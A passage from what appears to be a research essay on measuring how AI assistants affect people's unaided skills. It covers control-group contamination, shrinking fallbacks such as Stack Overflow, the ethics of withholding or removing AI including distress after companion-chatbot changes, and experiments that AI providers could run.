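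The adjustment doesn't make a small trial more precise, because it widens the confidence interval as it scales up the estimate. Kim and colleagues found that the rule made almost no difference to reviewers' scores, with an interval of about 0.07 points either way on a six-point scale. If the survey's figures for AI use apply to the randomised reviewers, the interval for the effect of use is about 0.1 points either way. With the detector's figures, it is more than half a point either way, which could decide whether a paper is accepted.

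### How AI reaches people who are supposed to avoid it

The most obvious way for people in a comparison group to get AI help is to use another assistant. Cruces and colleagues told participants not to leave the experiment's web page, but 31% of the control group left it during the task. The software saved each person's answer every minute. In 6% of the control group, the researchers found direct traces of a chatbot, such as its typical formatting or pieces of the conversation. Another 7% had left the page and their word counts had jumped suddenly, as they did for people who pasted from the assistant. Both checks would have missed someone who read an answer on a phone and retyped it in their own words. The task took only about 20 minutes, whereas people in a holdout lasting years would face the same temptation every day.

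AI is also built into other software. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that a control group with ordinary internet access may get AI help from the search engine. A randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, described in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), found that people clicked through to websites 39.8% less when Google displayed an AI summary. People in a no-AI group who search the web may therefore be reading little besides AI summaries.

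Researchers have to decide what counts as using AI. The ICML ban exempted accidental AI use in search engines and grammar checkers, whereas *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ten programmers working on unfamiliar code, barred its no-AI group even from AI summaries in search results. A stricter rule separates the groups better but removes a fallback people would normally have. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so working "without AI" always means working with some older tool.

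AI help that comes through colleagues is harder to track. A programmer in the no-AI group may ask a coworker, who asks Claude and passes on the answer. The programmer can then truthfully report no AI use, and no usage log will show otherwise. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover and note that it is most likely in classes, laboratories and workplaces, where people share what they know.

AI use during the unaided test distorts the score itself. Suppose the AI users in the worked example would score 50 unaided and the never-users 66, and anyone who cheats scores 82. If 30% of the users and 10% of the never-users cheat, the averages are 59.6 and 67.6, so the measured erosion is 8 points instead of 16. Cheating is unlikely to be equally common in both groups, since AI access during practice made the Middlebury students more likely to cheat afterwards. The rule-breakers in the pilot studies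 by Shen and Tamkin used AI on the final quiz as well as the programming tasks, even after stricter warnings. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a more extreme possibility, in which an AI agent completes the whole study for the participant.

### Remedies and what they cost

Software that blocks AI stops casual use. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest lending people restricted laptops or blocking AI sites across a network. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an online study of negotiation, disabled copying, pasting and dragging text while participants worked. None of these measures stops someone from photographing the screen. The browser extension in the two-week ChatGPT trial could also miss the use of another AI assistant on a phone. An employer may be unable to remove AI from software its staff need.

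Asking participants not to use AI is sometimes enough. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), participants on the research platform Prolific showed no sign of AI use after a polite request to avoid it, though there was no way to confirm who had used it. A request may work less well on a difficult test that pays for correct answers, because people have more reason to cheat on such a test than on a survey.

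Supervised testing gives the most benefit for the effort because researchers only have to watch people during a two-hour test, whereas watching them for two years isn't feasible. Supervision prevents most cheating on the test, but it doesn't stop the control group from using AI in the months before, so the trial still needs a good estimate of how much they used.

Assigning whole schools or teams reduces help from colleagues, because the people who usually share answers are all under the same rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing groups to match the way that effects spread between people. The price is a larger sample. Classmates tend to have similar scores, so 25 pupils in one class provide less information than 25 pupils from 25 classes. The required number of pupils rises by a factor of

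1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number tested in each class and *r* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and *r* at 0.2, the trial needs 5.8 times as many pupils. That can still be worthwhile if pupils would otherwise share so much that the two groups barely differed. It won't stop them from using AI at home.

A staggered rollout gives everyone the assistant eventually, but in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. People may accept this more readily than a ban, and companies often introduce products in stages. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the assistant, perhaps long before any skill has faded, and it requires people who don't already have AI. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, of which 95%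 had already introduced AI coding agents. A staggered rollout at those companies could measure the effect of adding a new agent, but not the effect of having AI at all.

Researchers can also encourage AI use instead of forbidding it. They might give a random half of participants free training or a subscription, leave the others alone, and then adjust the results for how much each group actually used AI. Nobody has to give up AI, so the developers who refused METR's trial would not have that reason to refuse this one. But encouragement usually changes behaviour only a little. If it raises use from 60% to 75%, the trial needs 44 times as many participants as one where everyone in one group uses AI and nobody in the other does, and testing that many people under supervision would be very expensive. Where nearly everyone already uses AI, researchers would have to encourage people to use it less,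 or to ask it for hints instead of answers.

### When both groups lose the same help

Even if no one in a holdout group uses AI, other people's AI use can change the conditions the group works in. Suppose help from forums and colleagues used to add 8 points to the score of anyone working without AI. If people stop posting on the forums and colleagues stop answering questions because they now use AI, the holdout group loses those 8 points.

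| | Help still available | Help gone |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | 82 | 82 |
| Never-users | 66 | 58 |
| AI users working without AI | 50 | 42 |
| Measured baseline erosion | 16 | 16 |
| Measured net gain | 16 | 24 |

The never-users have lost 8 points without using an assistant, and AI users working without theirs are now 24 points below where they would be if AI had never arrived. Because the trial compares the two groups, it still shows 16 points of erosion, the same as before. The assistant's measured net gain has risen by half, even though the product hasn't improved, because the never-users now perform worse.

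Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, shows how far such a fallback can shrink. PPC Land gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Users posted 1,442 questions in July 2026, 0.7% of the number in the record month of March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the true fall is probably slightly larger.

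The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many newcomers found the site's moderators hostile. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the start of a faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. But the number fell much faster after 2022, by 92% in three years. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on the site dropped by 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites and to mathematics forums. Users of the Russian and Chinese sites had limited access to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. AI is now so good at mathematics that those forums would no longer serve as a comparison.

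Programmers can still read the roughly 24 million questions already on the site, so someone in a holdout group who works with a ten-year-old library has lost little. Someone using a library released this year, however, may find no answer and nobody to ask. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* notes that routine questions bring most of the traffic, so a site that loses them to AI may shrink even if it still handles the unusual ones.

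Searching Stack Overflow, the fallback for programmers without AI, was itself a fairly new habit. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, developers used to ask colleagues instead. A programmer who gives up AI today may find that the habit of asking colleagues has gone too.

Researchers could look for a loss shared by AI users and never-users by testing never-users every year, once with access to the web and colleagues and once without. If scores fell only on the test with outside help, the likely cause would be a decline in that help. Researchers could also set equivalent tasks in old and new programming libraries, since a decline in forum activity should affect work with the new ones more. If whole offices stopped using AI at the same time, colleagues might start helping each other again, but no office has enough people to restore activity on a worldwide forum.

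### Who still avoids AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. Many of the billions of people who are not among them are young children or have no internet connection, so they make a poor comparison for an office worker or a programmer. Among people who could easily use AI at work, non-users are becoming unusual. Only 8.5% of the ICML reviewers who were free to use AI said they had not, and non-users in the survey mostly saw little need for it or objected on principle.

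The conference data also give a rough measure of how much such people differ. The detector classed 59% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban and 29% among those who had asked to use AI, a gap of 30 points. Among reviewers assigned by chance, the gap was 13 points. More than half of the difference between the volunteers therefore seems to reflect the kind of people they were rather than the rule they worked under. These figures measure AI use, not skill, but people whose habits differ that much may well differ in ability too.

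The organisers dealt with this by randomising only reviewers who would accept either rule. About half of all reviewers said they would, while a third wanted to use AI and a sixth wanted the ban. This method avoids assigning people a rule they don't want and makes refusals less likely. But it leaves out the keenest AI users, as METR's trial did, and its results apply only to people without strong feelings about AI.

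In the Chinese county, pupils who had never used AI resembled future users before those users started, but by June 2025 they already made up only about a fifth of pupils. As more people take up AI, the remaining non-users are increasingly likely to have a special reason for not using it, such as strict parents or a job that forbids it.

Researchers looking for people who have never used AI would do better to recruit those who have not yet had to decide whether to use it. An education authority could randomly choose which primary schools introduce AI assistants this year and which wait three years, then test both groups of pupils under supervision. Some pupils in the waiting schools would still use AI on a parent's phone, and the researchers would have to measure how many. Most adults have already decided whether to use AI, so a trial that recruits them now will usually compare heavier use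 with lighter use.

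## The ethics of withdrawing and withholding AI

A researcher puts people at risk in different ways by withholding AI, removing it or supplying it, as the worked example shows. An education authority that makes some primary schools wait three years for AI assistants is withholding something their pupils never had. The developers who refused to join METR's trial objected to losing a tool they already used. In the Turkish school trial, the pupils who had been given an unrestricted chatbot did worst on the exam.

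| What the researcher does | Worker's score after a year | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the assistant from the start | 66 instead of 82 | 16 points for as long as the holdout lasts |
| Removes it after a year of use | 50 instead of 82 | 32 points for as long as it is gone |
| Supplies it to someone who would have done without | 50 unaided instead of 66 | 16 points whenever the assistant is missing, perhaps for years |

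Taking AI away from a worker does twice as much harm per day as withholding it, because the worker has lost skill as well as the assistant. A withdrawal test most needs to include the people whose skills have eroded most, but it also hurts them the most.

### When researchers can honestly be unsure

Medical researchers usually justify assigning treatments at random by appealing to equipoise, which means uncertainty about which group will be better off. Few doctors are exactly undecided, so the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987 that disagreement among informed experts is enough to justify a trial.

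Equipoise is easiest to defend when researchers withhold AI from people who have never used it, since trials have found both gains and losses in unaided performance. But experts can disagree about how pupils with AI will do in exams in two years even if they agree that those pupils will hand in better homework this term. Whether AI benefits people overall depends on how often they will have to work without it, as in the worked example. An expert who expects the assistant to be almost always available would consider withholding it a clear loss.

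Uncertainty is also hard to sustain over several years, because new evidence arrives and the product changes. Doubts about the assistant available in the first year of a holdout do not justify withholding a much better one in the third. Researchers would have to reconsider at least every year whether withholding is still justified, using results from other studies as well as their own.

Equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which condition is better for participants, rarely justifies a short removal, because experimenters expect regular users to work less well during an afternoon without their assistant. Researchers have to justify the removal as they would justify taking blood from healthy volunteers, on the grounds that the harm is small, the volunteers agree to it and other people benefit. Over several weeks, it becomes uncertain again which condition is better, because people without the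 assistant may relearn skills or, as in the two-week ChatGPT trial, feel slightly less lonely.

Supplying AI becomes harder to justify as evidence of harm grows. Given the results from Turkey and the Chinese county, a researcher who gives pupils an unrestricted chatbot for mathematics practice has reason to expect lower exam marks. If most pupils already use one at home, the trial may add little to their use, although the school's approval could encourage them to use it more.

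### Lost marks, lost pay and missed growths

In the Turkish trial, exam marks counted towards pupils' grades, so a loss of about 5 marks in 100 could lower their grades. Higher practice scores, which also counted, may have made up for it. A school could protect pupils by adding the average difference between the groups to the lower group's marks before recording them.

Workers can lose income when a study withdraws AI. A freelance programmer paid by the project earns less per hour if each project takes longer. Oh and colleagues paid participants about $48 for four working days without AI, which would not cover many hours of overtime. Higher payments compensate people better, but they can tempt those who can least afford a bad week at work to take part.

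In medicine, withdrawing or withholding AI can harm patients who never joined the trial and whom the doctor's consent does not cover. If AI helps a doctor find growths, the doctor is more likely to miss one in a patient examined on a day without it. That risk is greater still if using AI also weakens unaided detection, as the Polish colonoscopy result suggests it might.

### Distress when a companion changes or disappears

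The best evidence on distress comes from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning users, and chatbots that had flirted the day before began changing the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts on Replika forums from the month before with 9,721 from the weeks after. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described such problems, but 32 of those attributed them to changes in the chatbot.

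Those users still had a companion, but it now rejected them, which may hurt more than finding an app switched off. The retirement of GPT-4o, once ChatGPT's default model, differed from both cases because users could still talk to its successor. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

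*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used a protest hashtag in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai argues that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into collective protest. People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so these percentages don't show how common attachment is among users generally. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison in which Replika's change provoked stronger signs of loss than the switch to GPT-5.

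Neither leaving a minor with an AI companion nor taking it away is clearly safe. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide led to legal and regulatory pressure. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, consider the ban much needed but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users objected that teenagers also relied on such apps for comfort and creativity, and asked for narrower restrictions. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people could easily sign up with a false age, so reactions to the ban may come from both users who lost access and users who kept it.

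*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made the widest comparison, using software to classify 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each of 19 such events. It used three unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends. At an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 100 posts in 10,000 expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 111 would afterwards, though the margin of error for this estimate includes no change. The odds of stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the initial rise in about two weeks.

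After the change, the odds of posts expressing loneliness rose by 49% more where the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. That gap shrank by almost 4% a day and at that rate would have closed in under two weeks.

These figures may exaggerate how much individual users' feelings changed. Do and colleagues mostly selected events that had already provoked documented complaints. Different people may also have been posting. Daily posts on the Replika forums quadrupled after the update, and upset users may have been more likely to write.

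Switching off a coding assistant for an afternoon is unlikely to cause anything similar. But some people use general-purpose assistants as companions, so researchers planning a longer removal should first ask participants how attached they are to the assistant. They could then exclude the most attached users or give them extra support, although they would learn less about the people who rely on AI most.

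### What counts as consent on a platform

Facebook's emotional contagion study caused the best-known dispute over experimenting on users without asking them. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether this changed what they wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

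Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on digital research, identifies two main complaints. Participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The three researchers had argued in their paper that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy counted as informed consent. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) objects that the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, requires more.

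PNAS's editors let the paper stand. In their *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014), they noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but they were concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

Tal Yarkoni defended Facebook's emotional contagion study on the grounds that Facebook manipulated its feeds all the time, that the study only removed content and invented none, and that Facebook had a better reason than usual for this manipulation. Surrence (2014), in *The Problem With the Facebook Emotional Contagion Study*, finds this an unsatisfying defence of waiving consent and points out that two of the researchers did not work for Facebook.

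An AI provider's terms of service could similarly allow it to hold back a feature from some accounts. Accepting those terms may be enough consent for losing a minor feature for a few weeks. It is not meaningful consent to going without an assistant for three years, or to using a version that the provider suspects of weakening skills, because few people would expect either. The provider would have to contact people anyway to test what they can do unaided, so it has little excuse for not asking for their consent at the start.

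### Why people object to experiments

Public anger does not prove that an experiment was wrong. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Participants often objected to comparing two policies by random assignment, even though people considered it appropriate to impose either policy on everyone without testing it. This seems to be partly because people believe that experts already know, or should know, what works. Some people also seem to think that a policy requires consent when it applies to half a population but not when it applies to everyone.

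Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the statistics behind experiment aversion. Suppose 20 people in 100 object only to policy A and another 20 only to policy B. Each policy has 80% support, but 40 people object to something in an experiment that includes both, even if nobody dislikes experiments as such. When they corrected the analysis, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested.

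Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, answered this criticism by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment comparing them. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies, so some aversion to experiments seems real. A school trial of AI would probably provoke both reactions, since some parents object to AI and others to their child missing out on it.

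### Whether a rollout is also an experiment

*Terracotta*, an article about software for classroom research, argues that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is already running an uncontrolled experiment. The pupils face the same risk of inferior teaching as they would in a trial, but the teacher learns less. In a set of slides, Meyer (2019) goes further, arguing that organisations able to randomise often have an ethical obligation to find out what their policies do.

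This argument is especially strong for AI because the suspected harm is hard to see. If assistants slowly erode skills and everyone gets them at once, there is no group without them for comparison. A trial with a few hundred people in each group could detect a loss that would go unnoticed after a release to hundreds of millions.

The best reply is that people can choose whether to use a released product, whereas members of a hidden holdout don't know that someone has chosen for them. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists related objections from the political scientist Stéphane Baele, including that trials treat equals unequally, use people as means when run without asking for consent, and leave researchers' responsibility for harm unsettled. A company also has a commercial interest in the result, and if it suppresses an unwelcome finding, the public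 learns nothing from a trial that disadvantaged its participants.

The comparison with a rollout justifies withholding AI much better than removing it. If everyone would otherwise get a product with unknown long-term effects, delaying it for a few randomly chosen people adds little risk, particularly if they know about the trial and can leave. But people whose assistant is taken away would otherwise have kept using it. The comparison also doesn't justify giving people a version that they would never otherwise have used and that researchers expect to weaken their skills.

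### Surprise and informed consent

Someone who knows their AI assistant will be removed on Friday can practise on Thursday, finish the hardest work early or ask a colleague to be available. Removing the assistant without notice, as Liu and colleagues did in a short online task, prevents this, but people can't consent to a removal they don't know about.

Notice may also reduce distress. In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 26 people talked with an AI companion that then ended the interaction with or without warning. Those who were warned felt less loss, especially if they had become attached, though the sample was tiny. Do and colleagues found no clear difference in the immediate reaction to announced and unannounced changes, but with only 19 events they could easily have missed a real difference.

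Researchers can resolve much of the conflict by asking participants to consent to a removal without telling them its date. Participants might agree that the assistant will be off for two hours on one working day in the next three months, and list days when this must not happen. With about 60 working days available, the chance that it will happen tomorrow starts at less than 2%, so few people would prepare specially, though some might still practise more in general. Participants would also tend to exclude days with exams or deadlines, so the test would miss the times when losing AI matters most.

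Deception is harder to defend. The experimenters who staged a ChatGPT fault for 71 students gave them no chance to consent to losing the tool. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining an experiment afterwards when disclosing it in advance might distort the results. That may be acceptable for a laboratory task with trivial stakes, if participants can also have their data deleted, but a later explanation does not undo harm such as a lower grade or a missed deadline.

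### Withdrawal trials in medicine

Doctors also run trials that take away a treatment that seems to be working. In a randomised withdrawal trial, patients first take the drug and are then randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. Equipoise, or real uncertainty about which option is better, is often plausible because doctors may not know whether a patient who is now well still needs the drug.

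Lewis, Marston and colleagues (2021), in *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, studied 478 British patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued, and the others switched gradually to a placebo. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. Patients who got worse could go back to treatment without ruining the result, because the trial measured relapse.

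An AI trial could copy this by letting participants restore the assistant when a task becomes unmanageable and recording when they do. It could also reduce their use in stages. Doctors lower doses gradually partly because withdrawal symptoms can look like a relapse. Similarly, the disruption of losing an assistant can look like lost skill.

Medical researchers have also hidden the date of withdrawal from participants. In *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor Discontinuation Syndrome*, Rosenbaum, Fava and colleagues (1998) replaced patients' antidepressants with a placebo for five to eight days without telling them when. No placebo can replace an AI assistant, however, so participants will notice its removal immediately, and their expectations may affect how they perform. Neither medical withdrawal trials nor AI withdrawal tests can show how people would have fared had they never used the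 drug or the AI.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Removing AI for a short time burdens participants much less. A two-hour test takes up one-fortieth as much working time as a two-week removal and can still measure how well people work without AI that day. It can't show whether they would recover their skills or go back to asking colleagues for help.

Simulated tasks protect third parties. Doctors can look for growths in recorded colonoscopies, and pilots can practise failures in a simulator. Researchers also know how many growths a recording contains, so they can count the ones a doctor misses, which they can't do reliably with real patients. But doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual, and watching a recording does not test how well they handle the camera.

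People should be able to leave without a penalty. The KAIST participants could quit at any time, but they received payment when they completed the study, which gave them a reason to continue even if they were struggling. Paying people for each day would weaken that pressure. Researchers should still invite people who leave to take the final test, since those who struggle most without AI are probably the most likely to quit.

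Participants also need to know when the assistant will come back. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, about 160 users of AI companions imagined an update that made their companion cold. Those told they could return to the old version expected to mourn less, averaging 39 on a 100-point scale, than those with no way back, who averaged 51. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change was reversible could get trapped in repeated attempts to fix it. A guaranteed return date might reassure participants without prompting such attempts.

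Longer trials need stopping rules, which specify in advance what evidence of harm would end them. AI's obvious benefits appear at once, while skill loss may take years to show up, as it did in the Chinese entrance exams. A rule based on early productivity could therefore end a holdout before researchers could detect skill loss. Researchers should also base the rule on unaided tests, safety and distress. They must also account for repeated checks, because five checks at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time.

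Giving the control group access later makes withholding fairer, though it ends the comparison. Later access does not help people whose skills have suffered from using AI. They would need support such as extra teaching or paid time to practise.

An independent board should approve these arrangements and have the power to stop the trial. University researchers usually need such approval, but a private company may have no legal duty to seek it. The board could also require the company to register the trial in advance and commit to publishing the results, so that it cannot hide a finding that its product has harmed users.

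## What an AI provider could learn from its own experiments

Unlike outside researchers, an AI provider can randomly change how its assistant behaves for millions of people, and it knows when each of them signed up. But its records cover only assisted work, and its usual measures are a poor guide to what people can do without AI.

### Why growing use is ambiguous

Two hypothetical workers each scored 60 alone and 80 with an assistant a year ago. The first worker's assistant has improved a great deal, so that worker now scores 92 with it and still 60 alone. The second, the worker from the earlier example, now scores 82 with the assistant and 50 alone. The session gain is now 32 points for both. If people use an assistant more when it adds more, both workers will use it more than they did a year ago and be equally reluctant to cancel.

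| What the provider sees | If the product got better | If fallbacks got weaker |
|---|---|---|
| More messages per person | The assistant can handle more kinds of task | People can no longer do some tasks alone, or have nobody else to ask |
| Fewer cancellations | Subscribers get more for their money | Going without has become harder |
| Higher ratings | The answers are better | People are more grateful for help, or less able to spot a bad answer |

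A worse product can even increase use. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewording their searches to finish the same task, and only gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Measuring task success helps a little because it could distinguish the worker who scores 92 from the one who scores 82. But people bring harder tasks to a better assistant, so the success rate may not change even when the assistant improves. Anthropic reports from an observational study of Claude conversations that AI could speed up some tasks by 80%, but such a figure measures, at best, the gain during a session.

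A provider's data also cover different people from most trials. Fan notes that professional usage data come mostly from people who already have the relevant skill, while participants in randomised experiments are mostly students and novices. A company therefore can't assume that the loss measured among beginners in a trial applies to the experienced programmers in its records.

### Ratings before and after people act

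Ratings depend on what users have noticed, so they are a less direct measure of benefit than they appear. Sharma and colleagues found low approval among users who had acted against their own values, but above-average approval among users who had adopted a false belief. People who have come to believe in a conspiracy don't know that something went wrong, as they would if they regretted sending a message. Skill loss is probably more like the false belief, because people may not discover it until they have to work without AI.

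This matters for training as well as measurement, since companies use human preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would like best. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. Picking from more replies made little difference to how often the winning reply took over the user's judgment. On these prompts, training towards such preferences would have neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

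The study has limits that any provider would face. Privacy rules restricted it to single conversations, so it could not follow a person from one week to the next. Someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the study had to use rated conversations to look for a trend over a year. Potentially harmful interactions became more common among these, but the cause is unclear because the mix of rated conversations also changes. As assistants make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of those rated.

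### What providers have published

No AI provider appears to have published a long-term experiment that withheld its assistant from ordinary users and then tested what they could do alone. Companies may have run such experiments privately.

Providers have published shorter tests. Shen and Tamkin's programming-library experiment, which Anthropic presents as its own research, included an unaided quiz but involved 52 people and a single session.

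OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group studied with Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other students were offered one of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem instead of just answering it. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than the control group. In neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced study time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

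The study sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and OpenAI acknowledges that what matters is whether the gains last. The study also tested a mode designed for teaching, so it doesn't show what happens to students who use ChatGPT in the ordinary way and ask for the answer.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports on an experiment that researchers at Bocconi University in Italy ran with more than 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of students' work on a real-world assignment. Because the students with access had ChatGPT's help during the assignment, this is evidence of a net gain but not of what they could do without it.

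A trial in Estonia could come much closer to measuring baseline erosion. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial in which roughly 20,000 upper-secondary students use a version of ChatGPT adapted to Estonian teaching. According to Apolitical, the University of Tartu is running the trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and will combine students' chat logs with standardised tests and measures of motivation and persistence. OpenAI had not published long-term results as of March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact*.

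How much the trial can show about erosion will depend on how much AI its comparison group uses and on who supervises the tests. OpenAI's measurement system delivers some of its cognitive tests through ChatGPT, which makes current users easy to test but could miss people who have stopped using it.

### Delaying access for some new accounts

In the most direct experiment, the provider would admit most new users immediately and ask a random 1% to wait six months. It would describe the trial at sign-up and get consent before assigning anyone to a group, so that both groups contained only people willing to wait and be tested. At the end, it would test both groups without AI, including people who never came back.

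The difference in scores would measure the effect of getting this particular assistant six months earlier, compared with whatever people used in the meantime. Many of them would use a rival assistant, which would shrink the difference. If the two groups scored the same, the provider could conclude that its assistant erodes skills no more than the alternatives do, but not that it is harmless.

Some new accounts belong to people who have already used AI, so the provider could ask about past use at sign-up and analyse newcomers separately. It could also run the trial where people have few alternatives, such as in a company that allows its staff only one assistant. Or it could delay a new feature that no competitor offers, although the trial would then measure only the effect of that feature.

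A provider that makes some people wait six months for an assistant may lose them to competitors. It would be easier to give everyone an assistant and vary how it helps.

### Randomising hints and full answers

In this design, one random group gets an assistant that offers hints first, and another gets one that provides full answers. After several months, the provider tests both groups without AI. Subtracting one group's erosion from the other's removes the never-user path (N) from the calculation:

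(N − unaided score after full answers) − (N − unaided score after hints) = unaided score after hints − unaided score after full answers

Suppose people who had hints score 58 without AI and people who had full answers score 50. Full answers then caused 8 points more erosion than hints, but the trial can't show how either group compares with people who never used AI. Negative erosion in the table means people learned from the assistant.

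| Never-users would score | Erosion from hints | Erosion from full answers |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 8 | 16 |
| 54 | −4 | 4 |
| 45 | −13 | −5 |

The trial result would be the same in all three rows. In the first, people who used either style do worse on their own than people who never used AI. In the second, only those given full answers do worse, and in the third, both groups do better. The Turkish school trial could distinguish these possibilities because it also had classes without AI.

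A provider choosing between two styles needs to keep them distinct, though it may not need to know which row is true. Keeping them distinct is difficult because users partly determine what help they get. Li and colleagues took real messages from people playing board games with an assistant's help and reworded them, keeping the rest of the conversation the same. When a message became a direct request for the next move, all four AI models they tested were more likely to supply it. If a hint-giving assistant supplies the answer whenever someone asks for it, the two groups may end up with much the same help, but if it never does, people may take the question to a rival.

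The provider should analyze all users as part of their original group, including those who leave it. Otherwise, the hints group might look more skilled only because impatient users had left.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have run a similar trial, although it varied the manner and topic of conversation and measured social life instead of skill. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic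 use.

The first version of the paper reported that people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, after adjusting for how long each person chatted. A revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Adjusting for chat time in the first version was risky because the assigned condition affected how long people chatted. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the engaging-voice group 6.16, so someone who chatted for six minutes was unusually keen for the text group but typical of the engaging-voice group. Comparing people with equal chat times therefore compares keen text users with average engaging-voice users, which loses the benefit of random assignment. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will look better than text even if the two have the same effect.

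People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. They were lonelier and more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavier use, so something else could have caused both. For example, a person who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and started talking to ChatGPT more.

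Every participant had a chatbot, and the group described as the control used ordinary ChatGPT by text. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that, without a group that had no chatbot, they can't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as holidays, caused either change. The lack of significant differences between conditions therefore doesn't show that chatbots have no effect. Participants also averaged only about five minutes of use a day, so we can learn little from the trial about people who talk to an assistant for hours.

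### Inviting users to an unaided test

In either experiment, the provider could randomly sample people from each group's original list, including those who have stopped using the assistant, and pay those who agree to take a supervised test. Every group should get the same tasks, drawn from something people often use AI for, such as finding a bug in a program.

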